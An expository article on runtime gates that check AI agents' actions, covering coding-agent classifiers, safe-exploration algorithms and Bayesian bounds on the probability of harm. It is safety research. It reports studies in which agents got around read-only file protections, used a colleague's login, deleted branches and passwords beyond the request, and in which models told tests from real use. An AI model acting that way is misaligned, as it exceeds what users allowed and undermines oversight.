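# Runtime rejection of actions under uncertainty about what counts as harm

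## The decision to allow or refuse an action

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running shell commands, editing files and sending requests to other services. Some of these actions cause irreversible damage. A runtime gate is a procedure that checks a proposed action before it runs and allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person. This differs from training, which shapes the agent's behaviour, and from the tests developers run before releasing the agent.

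Some commercial coding agents now include gates of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve commands one by one. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), users approved 97% of these prompts, many of them probably by reflex. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have by default sent the agent's actions to an automated classifier instead. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar reviewer.

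The gate's job is hard because nobody can give it a complete definition of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) formulates this problem mathematically. The safety constraint is unknown, and the gate must reject actions that are too likely to violate it, using only data that bear on the constraint.

### The loop

The agent proposes an action in a context that includes the conversation so far and the state of the files and services the agent can reach. The gate estimates the probability that the action will do harm and compares the estimate with a refusal threshold, C. The action runs if the estimate is at or below C. Otherwise the gate refuses it and a fallback follows, which may be to do nothing, retry, substitute a safer action or ask a person. The process then repeats for the agent's next action.

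*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Yoshua Bengio at the nonprofit LawZero, defines a guardrail as a predictor that estimates the downstream risks of candidate outputs and rejects outputs whose estimated risk exceeds a set threshold. Deployed gates tend not to use a numerical risk estimate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that first answers only yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and reasons at length only about what this first pass flags. Such a system still has a threshold, but the wording of the prompt sets it, which makes it harder to determine or to adjust by a known amount.

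The gate usually checks only some of an agent's actions. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox (an environment with restricted access) and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of those refusals the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

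The decision also depends on what counts as one action. An agent can write a script in one step and run it in the next with a command that looks harmless. Anthropic therefore instructs its classifier to judge the contents of the script and to treat a chain of joined commands as a single action.

### Why tests before release cannot replace the check

A gate is useful because developers cannot show in advance that an agent never does harm. The number of possible inputs is astronomical, so they cannot test every context. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls such tests spot checks and points out that they can reveal bad behaviour, but that finding none is weak evidence of safety because the tests may have missed the contexts where it occurs. A gate has to judge only the action at hand, which is a much smaller task than judging all possible actions.

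The tests are also unlike real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, lists narrow coverage, prompts that developers choose for their difficulty, and models that can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the last of these by asking 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. These scores show that models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they behave differently as a result, though a tester would have trouble ruling that out.

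Williams and colleagues tested a new model by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. In the categories where a comparison was possible, this method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for the older kind of evaluation. But it predicted a rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 for one misbehaviour of GPT-5.4, and the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000.

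Even a perfect forecast of how often something happens would not settle whether the gate should allow a particular action. Rates can also vary widely with the situation, as Lim and Neo (2026) show in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They continued real coding sessions with three recent models and steered each session towards a particular temptation. When a colleague's login was available, the models used it in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. When a file that they needed to change was read-only, they got around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions out of 100. After Lim and Neo added a written project rule against editing such files, two of the models stopped entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, still got around the protection in 13 sessions out of 100. An average over all these cases would be of little use to someone deciding whether to let the next command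 run.

A gate still needs testing. It can make mistakes, and the only way to learn how often it does is to run it on examples with known correct answers.

### What the action will do, and whether that is harm

An estimate of the probability of harm mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues write it, for a simple case, as a sum over the states of the world that could follow the action:

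P(harm | action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × P(harm | outcome)

The first factor is the facts of the situation, such as whether a command will delete one file or a thousand, or whether a database is a test copy or the one customers use. Anthropic's list of ways agents go wrong includes honest mistakes about facts like these, as when an agent assumes a shared resource is its own.

The second factor is what people want, permit or forbid. The same deletion can help one user and harm another, and the only difference may be what each user asked for. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if it falls outside what the user authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and also changes something or reads sensitive data. Reading an ordinary file that the user never mentioned is therefore not overeager, and neither is a drastic deletion that the user requested.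 In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents shown deleted the passwords along with the junk.

Users seldom write down which actions they authorise. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user consented to. The agent overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. When there is no such statement, a gate has to infer where the user's permission ends, just as the agent does. Even the line between a question and an order is unclear in practice. In Lim and Neo's sessions where the user only asked "how" or "why", the models edited files anyway in 6% to 31% of cases, depending on the model.

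Written rules reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five language models judged whether responses in real chats complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios. One dissenter in five is a low threshold for disagreement, and some of these rules are very broad (one requires a desire solely for humanity's benefit). But narrow rules can also produce disagreement. Lim and Neo had a person check their automated judge on ten sessions, using a rubric about whether the agent had edited files while answering a question. The person and the judge disagreed on three sessions, each time because the agent had changed only comments or documentation and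 the person did not think this counted.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* treats deciding what counts as harm as a normative choice that people have to make. The gate's role is to retain several interpretations of that choice instead of settling on one too early.

It is useful to keep the two factors separate because different evidence reduces the uncertainty in each. Facts can often be looked up. For example, Anthropic now gives its classifier the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. But the repository doesn't show what the user meant by a vague sentence, so the gate needs whatever else the user has said, or an answer to a question. The second factor also seems to be the harder one at present. In most of the misjudged dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded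 that the user had consented. Codex's reviewer also weighs the two factors separately. According to OpenAI, it can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones "with sufficient level of user authorization".

### Errors, beliefs and guarantees

A gate can make two kinds of error. A miss is a harmful action that the gate allows, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions allowed. A false block is an acceptable action that the gate refuses, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions refused. Engineers often call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. The two rates have different denominators. A gate that allows everything has a false-block rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%, but if harmful actions are rare, it is still right nearly all the time. Raising C reduces false blocks but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite, so reducing both requires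 better estimates.

The estimates come from hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a complete account of how the world behaves and what counts as harm, so it gives every action a probability of harm. Before any data arrive, the gate assigns each hypothesis a weight. These weights add up to 1 and are called the prior. The gate then updates them with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that hypothesis and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new weights are the posterior. The harm posterior consists of these weights and the probabilities of harm that follow from them.

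Guarantees about such a gate usually hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ, the failure probability, is the largest permitted chance that misleading data make the guarantee fail. With δ = 0.05, if the whole process were repeated many times with fresh data, the guarantee would hold in at least 95% of the repetitions. In the others it could fail, possibly without any sign. δ is different from the threshold C, which limits the estimated probability that a single action does harm.

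### Deleting old branches

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents overstepped. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a version-control system. Programmers have local branches on their own machines and remote ones on a server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

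Consider two hypotheses about this request, with invented probabilities. Under hypothesis A, the user wanted the remote branches deleted. The probability of harm is then 0.01, because the pattern might match a branch that somebody still needs. Under hypothesis B, the user meant only the local branches. The probability of harm is then 0.95 rather than 1, because the remote branches might have been dead, in which case nobody would mind losing them.

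Suppose the prior weights are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Earlier in the session, the user complained that the server had too many branches. Suppose this complaint is three times as probable from someone who wants remote branches deleted as from someone who doesn't. Multiplying each prior weight by its relative likelihood gives 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 for A and 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 for B. By Bayes' rule, dividing each by their sum gives posterior weights of 0.90 for A and 0.10 for B.

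One way to get a single number is to average over the posterior:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.009 + 0.095 = 0.104

Another is to take the highest probability of harm under any plausible hypothesis, which is 0.95. With C at 0.2, the averaging gate allows the deletion and the cautious gate refuses it.

Bengio and colleagues explain the difference with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their estimates works like a vote, and it goes wrong when the right member is in the minority. Using the highest estimate of harm instead gives a guarantee, because it cannot be lower than the estimate of the member who is right. In practice, hypotheses are not equally credible, so the method uses a plausibility cut-off, α, to decide which ones belong in the plausible set. A lower α admits more of them. In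 the example, B is included as long as α is no higher than 0.10.

If the weights are accurate, about 10 of every 100 such deletions will do harm. Averaging allows all 100 and so commits about 10 misses, while caution refuses all 100 and commits about 90 false blocks. If 10 wrecked repositories are too many, lowering C to 0.1 would make the averaging gate refuse. But averaging depends on accurate weights. With C at 0.2, its verdict flips once the weight of B passes roughly 0.20, so a factor-of-two error in guessing what the user meant is enough to change the outcome. The cautious verdict stays the same for any weight that keeps B in the plausible set.

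Asking the user "the remote ones too?" would resolve the uncertainty here, though it would interrupt them. An agent that works unattended for hours may have nobody to ask, and if an agent asks about everything, people go back to approving prompts without reading them.

The value of either kind of gate depends first on whether its probabilities can be trusted, since the 0.01, the 0.95 and the weights often come from another language model in practice. It also depends on how much work the gate refuses and how often it interrupts, when almost any action counts as harmful under some plausible hypothesis. Both gates also assume that one of the listed hypotheses is correct. If the user meant something that neither A nor B describes, even the highest probability of harm given by any hypothesis may be far too low. It is not yet clear what protection remains when every hypothesis is wrong.

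## Safe exploration: learning an unknown limit without crossing it

Research on safe exploration starts from a stricter default than either gate in the branch example. The algorithm refuses every action except a few that people already know to be safe, tries those, and uses the results to allow more. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind. One of its motivating cases is the treatment of spinal cord injuries with implanted electrodes. Physicians have to choose among many stimulation patterns, some of which are painful or set back recovery, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. Similar patterns tend to have similar effects, though, so a physician can start from a safe pattern and change it in small steps.

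The algorithm chooses from a finite set of actions, D. An unknown function f gives each action x a number f(x), and the action is safe if f(x) is at or above a limit h. After each action the algorithm receives a noisy measurement, f(x) plus a random error. It has to find the action with the highest f(x) without ever taking one whose f(x) is below h. In this first version, f is both the reward and the safety measure.

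Someone must therefore decide beforehand what f measures and where the limit lies. The algorithm learns only which actions cross that limit. Here, each hypothesis is one candidate for f, and under it each action's probability of harm is either 0 or 1.

### Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

SafeOpt's prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values of f at any list of actions are jointly normal. The kernel k(x, x') sets the covariance between the values at two actions. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the actions and ℓ is a length scale. Actions much closer together than ℓ have nearly equal values, while measuring one action gives almost no information about another that is several ℓ away.

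Bayes' rule then gives a normal posterior at every action. With a prior mean of zero, its mean and variance are:

μ(x) = kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k

The vector y contains the measurements, v is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured actions, and the vector k contains those between x and each measured action.

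As an invented example, suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and one measurement at action a gives 2. The posterior mean at any action is then 2k/1.25 and the variance is 1 − k²/1.25, where k is that action's kernel value with a. At a, k is 1, so the mean is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.45. At a neighbour b with k = 0.8, the mean is 1.28 and the standard deviation is 0.70. At a distant action with k = 0.1, the mean is 0.16 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1, so the measurement has hardly changed the prior there.

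SafeOpt turns each posterior into an interval with a lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − zσ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + zσ(x), where z sets the width. It intersects each new interval with the earlier ones for the same action, so lower bounds never fall and upper bounds never rise. It uses only the lower bound to decide whether an action is safe. The cautious gate likewise acts on the worst account that is still plausible instead of the average.

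### How the safe set grows

The safe set contains the actions that the algorithm currently certifies. To certify an action that nobody has tried, SafeOpt assumes that f cannot change abruptly. More exactly, it assumes that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant L

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L·d(x, x')

for every pair of actions, where d is the distance between them. If f were the height of a landscape, L would be its steepest slope.

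Now take an action x in the safe set. If its lower bound is correct, f(x) is at least l(x), and moving to x' can reduce the value by at most L·d(x, x'). Therefore

f(x') ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ l(x) − L·d(x, x').

The expansion rule follows directly: certify x' if some x in the safe set has l(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

Suppose l(x) = 1.2, h = 0.2 and L = 2. The value can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the rule certifies every action within (1.2 − 0.2)/2 = 0.5 of x. An action at that edge is only guaranteed a value of 0.2, the limit itself, so the algorithm has to try it before certifying anything further out. If measurements raise its lower bound to 0.8, the algorithm certifies everything within 0.3 of it, extending the safe set to 0.8 from x in that direction. If its true value is close to 0.2, growth in that direction stops. If the true constant were 4, the correct first radius would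 be 0.25, and some of the actions certified with L = 2 could be unsafe.

A trustworthy L is hard to find in practice, as Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. A common variant therefore drops the distance rule and certifies any action whose own lower bound reaches h. In the invented example, with z = 2 and h = 0.2, the neighbour b has a lower bound of 1.28 − 2 × 0.70 = −0.12 after one measurement at a, so the algorithm refuses it. Suppose three more measurements at a leave the average at 2. The effective noise variance falls to 0.0625, the lower bound at b rises to 0.24, and the algorithm certifies b although nobody has tried it. This variant still assumes smoothness, but through the kernel instead of L. If b's kernel value with a were much lower than 0.8, no number of measurements at a would be enough to certify b.

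### Choosing what to try next

SafeOpt can use its next trial to improve the reward or to enlarge the safe set, and it keeps a list of candidates for each. The first list contains the certified actions that could still be the best, meaning that their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. The second contains the "expanders", which are actions that would certify at least one new action if their measurement were as high as their upper bound. With u(x) = 1.6 in the example above, the optimistic radius is (1.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.7, so x is an expander if any uncertified action lies between 0.5 and 0.7 away. SafeOpt then tries the action with the widest interval on either list.

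A simpler rule is to take the certified action with the highest upper bound. Sui and colleagues tested that rule on 100 random functions and found that it sometimes got stuck. It skips poor actions at the edge of the safe set even when much better ones lie just beyond them. On average, SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value.

SafeOpt was also compared with other algorithms on real film ratings, with the safety limit set at the mean rating in the data. For one user, the algorithms started from *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5 out of 5. An algorithm with no safety limit recommended a film below the limit on its fourth try, while SafeOpt's first four recommendations were all above it. Across the whole test, SafeOpt did make unsafe recommendations, though very rarely. This can happen because real ratings may not follow the model that its safety guarantee assumes.

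### The guarantee and why it holds

With noisy measurements, the algorithm can learn f only to within some accuracy ε. Start from the initial safe actions and add every action that the expansion rule could certify if the algorithm knew f to within ε on the current set. Repeat this until nothing new appears. The result is the reachable set, and no algorithm limited to accuracy ε can certify more by this reasoning. The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, two things hold together:

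- every action the algorithm takes has f(x) ≥ h, in every round;
- after a finite number of rounds, the certified action with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best action in the reachable set.

If every interval contains the true value, for every action and in every round, then the inequality behind the expansion rule shows that each certified action is safe, and the algorithm takes only certified actions. The safety argument depends on chance only through this one event, which covers all rounds, so the bound on the failure probability does not grow with the length of the run.

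The price is that z has to be large enough to make the event likely. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, by Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), uses a simple formula for the case where the reward and a separate safety function are both random draws from Gaussian processes:

z² = 2 log(2|D|t²π²/6δ)

where |D| is the number of actions and t the round. The reasoning takes only a few lines. A normal variable lies more than z standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−z²/2). With this z, that is 6δ/(2|D|t²π²) for one action, one function and one round. Adding up over |D| actions and two functions gives 6δ/(π²t²), and the sum of 1/t² over all rounds is π²/6, so the total is δ. For 1,000 actions and δ = 0.05, the intervals extend 4.7 standard deviations each way in the first round and 6.4 in the hundredth.

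SafeOpt's own theorem assumes that f is a fixed function rather than a random draw, and that its complexity relative to the kernel (its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) has a known bound B. The formula then becomes z² = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where γ is the most information that t measurements can give about f. This is extremely conservative. With B = 1, γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the intervals in round 10 extend about 299 standard deviations each way. The 2018 paper uses a sharper result, z = B + s√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))), where s is the scale of the noise. With s = 1 and the other values unchanged, z is about 4.5.

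The second half of the theorem depends on the intervals narrowing. As long as the safe set stays the same, each trial goes to the widest interval on the two lists, so the widths shrink towards zero and eventually every expander's interval is narrower than ε. Suppose that some uncertified action x' in the reachable set is then one step from the safe set, meaning that f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x') ≥ h for some certified x. Since u(x) is at least f(x), x is an expander. Its interval is therefore narrower than ε, so l(x) is greater than f(x) − ε, and the rule certifies x'. The safe set therefore grows unless it already covers everything reachable. It can grow only finitely many times because D is finite, and the same narrowing of intervals identifies the best action inside it.

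### StageOpt and GoSafe

In many problems, safety and reward are different quantities, such as a treatment's comfort and its effect. StageOpt, the algorithm in the 2018 paper, allows several safety functions, each with its own limit, and certifies an action only if it meets every limit. It first uses trials to expand the set of safe actions until expanding it further would gain little, and then uses them to look for the best action in that set.

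The researchers used StageOpt in 564 trials over ten weeks with a tetraplegic patient who was practising gripping. A 32-channel electrode delivered one stimulation pattern per trial. The algorithm never chose an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns were better than the physicians' best choice. The study had only one patient, and the method assumes that the patient's response stays the same throughout, which would be false if rehabilitation succeeded.

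SafeOpt also cannot reach a safe region on the far side of a band of unsafe actions, because its expansion rule only certifies actions within a certain radius. *GoSafe* by Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) gets around this for robots, where somebody can often interrupt a trial before any damage occurs. The algorithm first runs SafeOpt from the usual starting position. It then varies the starting position as well, to learn which states its certified controllers can recover from. Finally, it tries uncertified controllers from anywhere in the search space. If the robot approaches the edge of the recoverable states, a backup controller takes over.

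The team tested this on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a motor-driven arm that has to keep it upright. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the controller, each between 0 and 1, and had to keep both the pole and the arm within 90 degrees of their targets. It ran 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 of the second stage before starting the global search. The backup controller interrupted most trials in that search, but the search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, which SafeOpt alone could not have reached. The pole never fell in any run.

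For comparison, a standard method that tolerates failures found a similarly good controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. The comparison is not entirely even, because the team gave this method a kernel with a longer length scale so that it would explore faster. Still, the experiment gives some idea of how many extra trials safety requires. GoSafe needed well over 100 trials to reach a result that the other method found in fewer than 30.

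### Sequences of actions and the way back

SafeOpt assumes that the same choices are available after every trial. This assumption fails for a robot that could drive into a hole and get stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) addresses this problem using a Markov decision process, which is a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. In the paper's version, the robot knows where each action leads but not which states are safe.

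Their algorithm lets the robot enter a new state only if the confidence bounds certify the state as safe, the robot can reach it from the current safe set, and a path of certified states leads back. To find the states with a way back, the algorithm starts from the current safe set and adds every certified state that has an action leading into it. It repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. The theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach and return from.

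The test used real elevation data from Mars and a simulated rover in an area of 120 by 70 metres. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the researchers set the limit at 25 to leave a margin. The limit applies only to climbing, so the rover could drive down into a crater and have no permitted way out. Over 525 rounds the algorithm explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area and made no unsafe move. When the researchers removed the check for a way back, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path onwards. When they removed the slope limit instead, it attempted an unsafe climb. A version that kept both checks but did not seek out expanders was safe and covered only a small part of the area.

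In these runs, Turchetta and colleagues fixed z² at 2, which gives intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations on each side, instead of using the widths that the theorem requires. They were aiming for safety in each round, not over the whole run. A normal variable falls more than 1.4 standard deviations below its mean about 8% of the time. The result is good evidence that the method works on this terrain, where the 25-degree limit gave some extra protection, but it doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

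Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) later built an add-on that is closer to a gate. Another algorithm proposes a decision, and the add-on uses a Gaussian process to learn whether that decision is safe. It explores only when the proposal requires it.

### Shields, which start from a model

A shield also blocks actions at runtime, but it calculates the danger from a model instead of learning it by trial. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield built from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows". *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to settings where outcomes are partly random. This shield needs a list of unsafe states and a model of how the surroundings behave. For each action, a program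 called a model checker computes the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next ten steps.

The shield allows an action with danger p if κp ≤ p_min, where p_min is the danger of the safest available action and κ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1. (The paper calls this setting δ, but it is not a failure probability.) With κ = 0.5, the shield allows anything up to twice the minimum danger, so the cut-off is 4% if the safest action has a 2% chance of disaster and 60% if it has a 30% chance. The agent therefore always has at least one allowed action, which a fixed refusal threshold does not guarantee, but there is no fixed ceiling on the risk. The calculation also assumes that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, so a series of allowed but poor choices can still end badly with high probability.

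In Pac-Man, where a state is unsafe if a ghost catches the player, a shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts, the player never won with or without the shield, although the shield improved the score. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was too few to keep the player from being surrounded. Its model of the ghosts was also imperfect because the team had estimated their behaviour from observations in smaller mazes. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a strict guarantee, but only when the safety-relevant dynamics are known.

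The probability of harm depends on how likely each outcome is and whether that outcome is harmful, and the methods treat these two factors differently. A shield is given which outcomes are harmful and models how likely they are, while the rover algorithm is given the outcomes and learns which of them are unsafe. SafeOpt learns the safety of each action directly from measurements, without separating the two factors.

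### What the guarantee requires

Even where the theory applies, safe exploration quickly becomes harder as the number of settings grows. SafeOpt's random-function test used a grid of 50 values for each of two settings, or 2,500 actions. With ten settings, 50 values each would give about 10¹⁷ actions. *Efficient sample selection for safe learning* (Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues, 2022) reduces the computation by replacing the exhaustive search of the grid with a series of smaller optimisation problems. Stronger assumptions can also help. *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) assumes that the limits are linear, and the number of measurements it needs then grows roughly with the cube of the number of settings.

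SafeOpt and its relatives rest on four assumptions:

- At least one action is safe from the outset. A prior with the same mean everywhere cannot certify anything by itself, so this knowledge has to come from people or from a simulation. For the rover, the starting states must also be connected by safe paths.
- The safety function is smooth, and somebody knows a bound on how fast or how irregularly it can change. The bound has to be available before the first trial, because the algorithm relies on it to choose even the first new action.
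- Each action yields a measurement of the safety function. The measurement must show how much margin was left, since the expansion rule converts margin into distance. A record that nothing went wrong is much less informative, and for a shell command it may be all there is.
- The algorithm can make many trials against the same unknown function. Repetition is what averages out the noise, and it helps only if yesterday's measurements still describe today's patient or machine.

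## The Bayesian bound on the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues derive a bound that needs none of these four assumptions. It does need a list of hypotheses that includes the true one with a prior weight above zero. The list may be infinite if it is countable, meaning that its members can be numbered. All the results below require the true hypothesis to be on the list with such a weight, and they also assume that the data record harm correctly. The gate must also be able to apply Bayes' rule to the whole list without error, which makes it the "Bayesian oracle" of the paper's title.

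Let w(i) be the posterior weight of hypothesis i after the data so far, and let r(i) be the probability of harm that hypothesis i assigns to the proposed action in its present context. Let i* be the true hypothesis. If i* were known, the gate would compare r(i*) with the refusal threshold C. Since i* is unknown, the aim is to compute an upper bound on r(i*) from quantities available to the gate.

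### Independent observations

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that no two hypotheses give the same distribution. Under these conditions, the true hypothesis eventually has more weight than any other. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the ratio of a wrong hypothesis's weight to the true one's by P(z | wrong)/P(z | true). The logarithm of this factor is negative on average, so the ratio shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate.

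Suppose a certain command fails half the time and a wrong hypothesis puts the failure rate at 60%. The logarithm of the wrong hypothesis's likelihood relative to the true one's then averages about −0.02 per observation. After 500 observations, the wrong hypothesis's probability relative to the true one's has typically fallen by a factor of about 27,000. If the wrong hypothesis puts the rate at 51%, the same drop takes about 51,000 observations.

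With infinitely many rivals the argument needs more care, and Bengio and colleagues rely on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) explains that the theorem guarantees convergence to the truth only on a set of hypotheses with prior probability 1. Any exceptions have a total prior probability of zero, so on a countable list, a hypothesis with positive prior weight can't be one of them. So with probability 1, the weight of i* tends to 1, and from some observation N onwards i* has the largest weight.

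The bound (Proposition 3.3 in the paper) then takes one line. Let j be the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. After observation N,

w(i*) r(j) ≥ w(j) r(j) ≥ w(i*) r(i*).

The first inequality holds because i* has the largest weight, and the second because j has the largest product. Dividing by w(i*) gives r(j) ≥ r(i*). A gate can therefore act on r(j), the estimate from a hypothesis that is both fairly credible and fairly alarming, and after some point it will never underestimate the probability of harm.

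The theorem guarantees only that the bound holds eventually, without specifying the N after which this happens. N depends on the data and on how similar the hypotheses are, as the 51% example shows. The gate cannot detect whether N has passed, because a wrong hypothesis can also lead for a long time, so at any given time the bound may not yet hold. The independence assumption also fits an agent poorly, because the agent's actions change what it observes next. Bengio and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic and treat the result mainly as a template.

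### Dependent observations

For the second result, each hypothesis gives a probability for the next observation given all earlier ones, so observations may depend on one another and conditions may drift. The weight of the true hypothesis no longer has to approach 1, because if another hypothesis makes the same predictions from some point on, their relative weights stay fixed. But the true hypothesis's weight is unlikely ever to fall very far, which is enough to bound the probability of harm.

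To see why, let M(z) = Σ w(i) P(z | i) be the gate's own forecast of the next observation, averaged over the hypotheses. Bayes' rule changes the weight of the truth from w(i*) to w(i*) P(z | i*)/M(z). The inverse of the weight therefore changes from 1/w(i*) to (1/w(i*)) × M(z)/P(z | i*). Since the data come from the true hypothesis, each z occurs with probability P(z | i*), which cancels when we take the average:

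Σ P(z | i*) × (1/w(i*)) × M(z)/P(z | i*) = (1/w(i*)) × Σ M(z) ≤ 1/w(i*)

The sums run over the observations that are possible under the truth, and M(z) adds up to at most 1 over these observations. The inverse weight therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

In an invented example, the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.5 and predicts an error message with probability 0.8, while its only rival predicts the message with probability 0.4. The weighted average of the two forecasts is 0.6. If the message appears, the weight of the true hypothesis rises to 0.67 and the inverse of that weight falls from 2 to 1.5. If the message doesn't appear, the weight falls to 0.25 and the inverse rises to 4. Under the true hypothesis's probabilities, the average inverse is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as before the observation.

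Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that a supermartingale that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/k of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the process to a share whose price never rises on average. If the price reached k times its starting value with probability greater than 1/k, an investor could make a profit on average by buying at the start and selling when the price reached that level.

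With k = 1/δ, the inverse weight reaches 1/δ times its starting value with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δ times its prior weight. This is Proposition 4.2, and it holds for the whole run, however long. SafeOpt has to widen its intervals from round to round to get the same kind of guarantee.

The floor can't be raised much without further assumptions. Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 0.1 and a single rival has 0.9. One possible first observation has probability 1 under the rival and 0.05 under the truth, and both make identical predictions from then on. In the 5% of cases where this observation occurs, the weight of the truth drops to about 0.0055 and stays there, just above the floor of 0.005 for δ = 0.05.

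### From the weight of the truth to a bound on harm

Write w₀(i*) for the prior weight of the truth. Since i* is one of the hypotheses, w(i*) r(i*) can't exceed the largest product of weight and harm on the list. Dividing by w(i*), and replacing it with its floor, gives Proposition 4.3:

r(i*) ≤ max w(i) r(i) / (δ w₀(i*))

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action. However, the denominator is usually so small that the right-hand side is above 1, in which case the bound places no limit on the probability of harm.

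We can get a better bound by ignoring the weights once a hypothesis has qualified as plausible. The method comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which uses it to predict how a human expert would act. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and includes a hypothesis in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the sum of its own weight and the weights of all those ranked above it.

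The top-ranked hypothesis always qualifies, so the set is never empty. The set is also finite, even when the list of hypotheses is infinite, because each new member multiplies the running total of the weights by at least 1/(1 − α), and that total can't exceed 1. If the top-ranked hypothesis has a weight of 0.6 and α is 0.05, the set has at most ten members.

Now choose α below δ w₀(i*). With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the truth never falls below δ w₀(i*), so it always stays above α. The running total is never more than 1, so any hypothesis with a weight of at least α qualifies. The truth is therefore in the plausible set at all times, and

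r(i*) ≤ the highest r(i) in the plausible set.

The bound is the paper's main result, Proposition 4.5. With probability at least 1 − δ, a gate that refuses whenever the highest estimate exceeds C allows only actions whose true probability of harm is at most C. The guarantee covers all times and contexts at once, so an agent gains nothing by searching for an action on which the bound fails.

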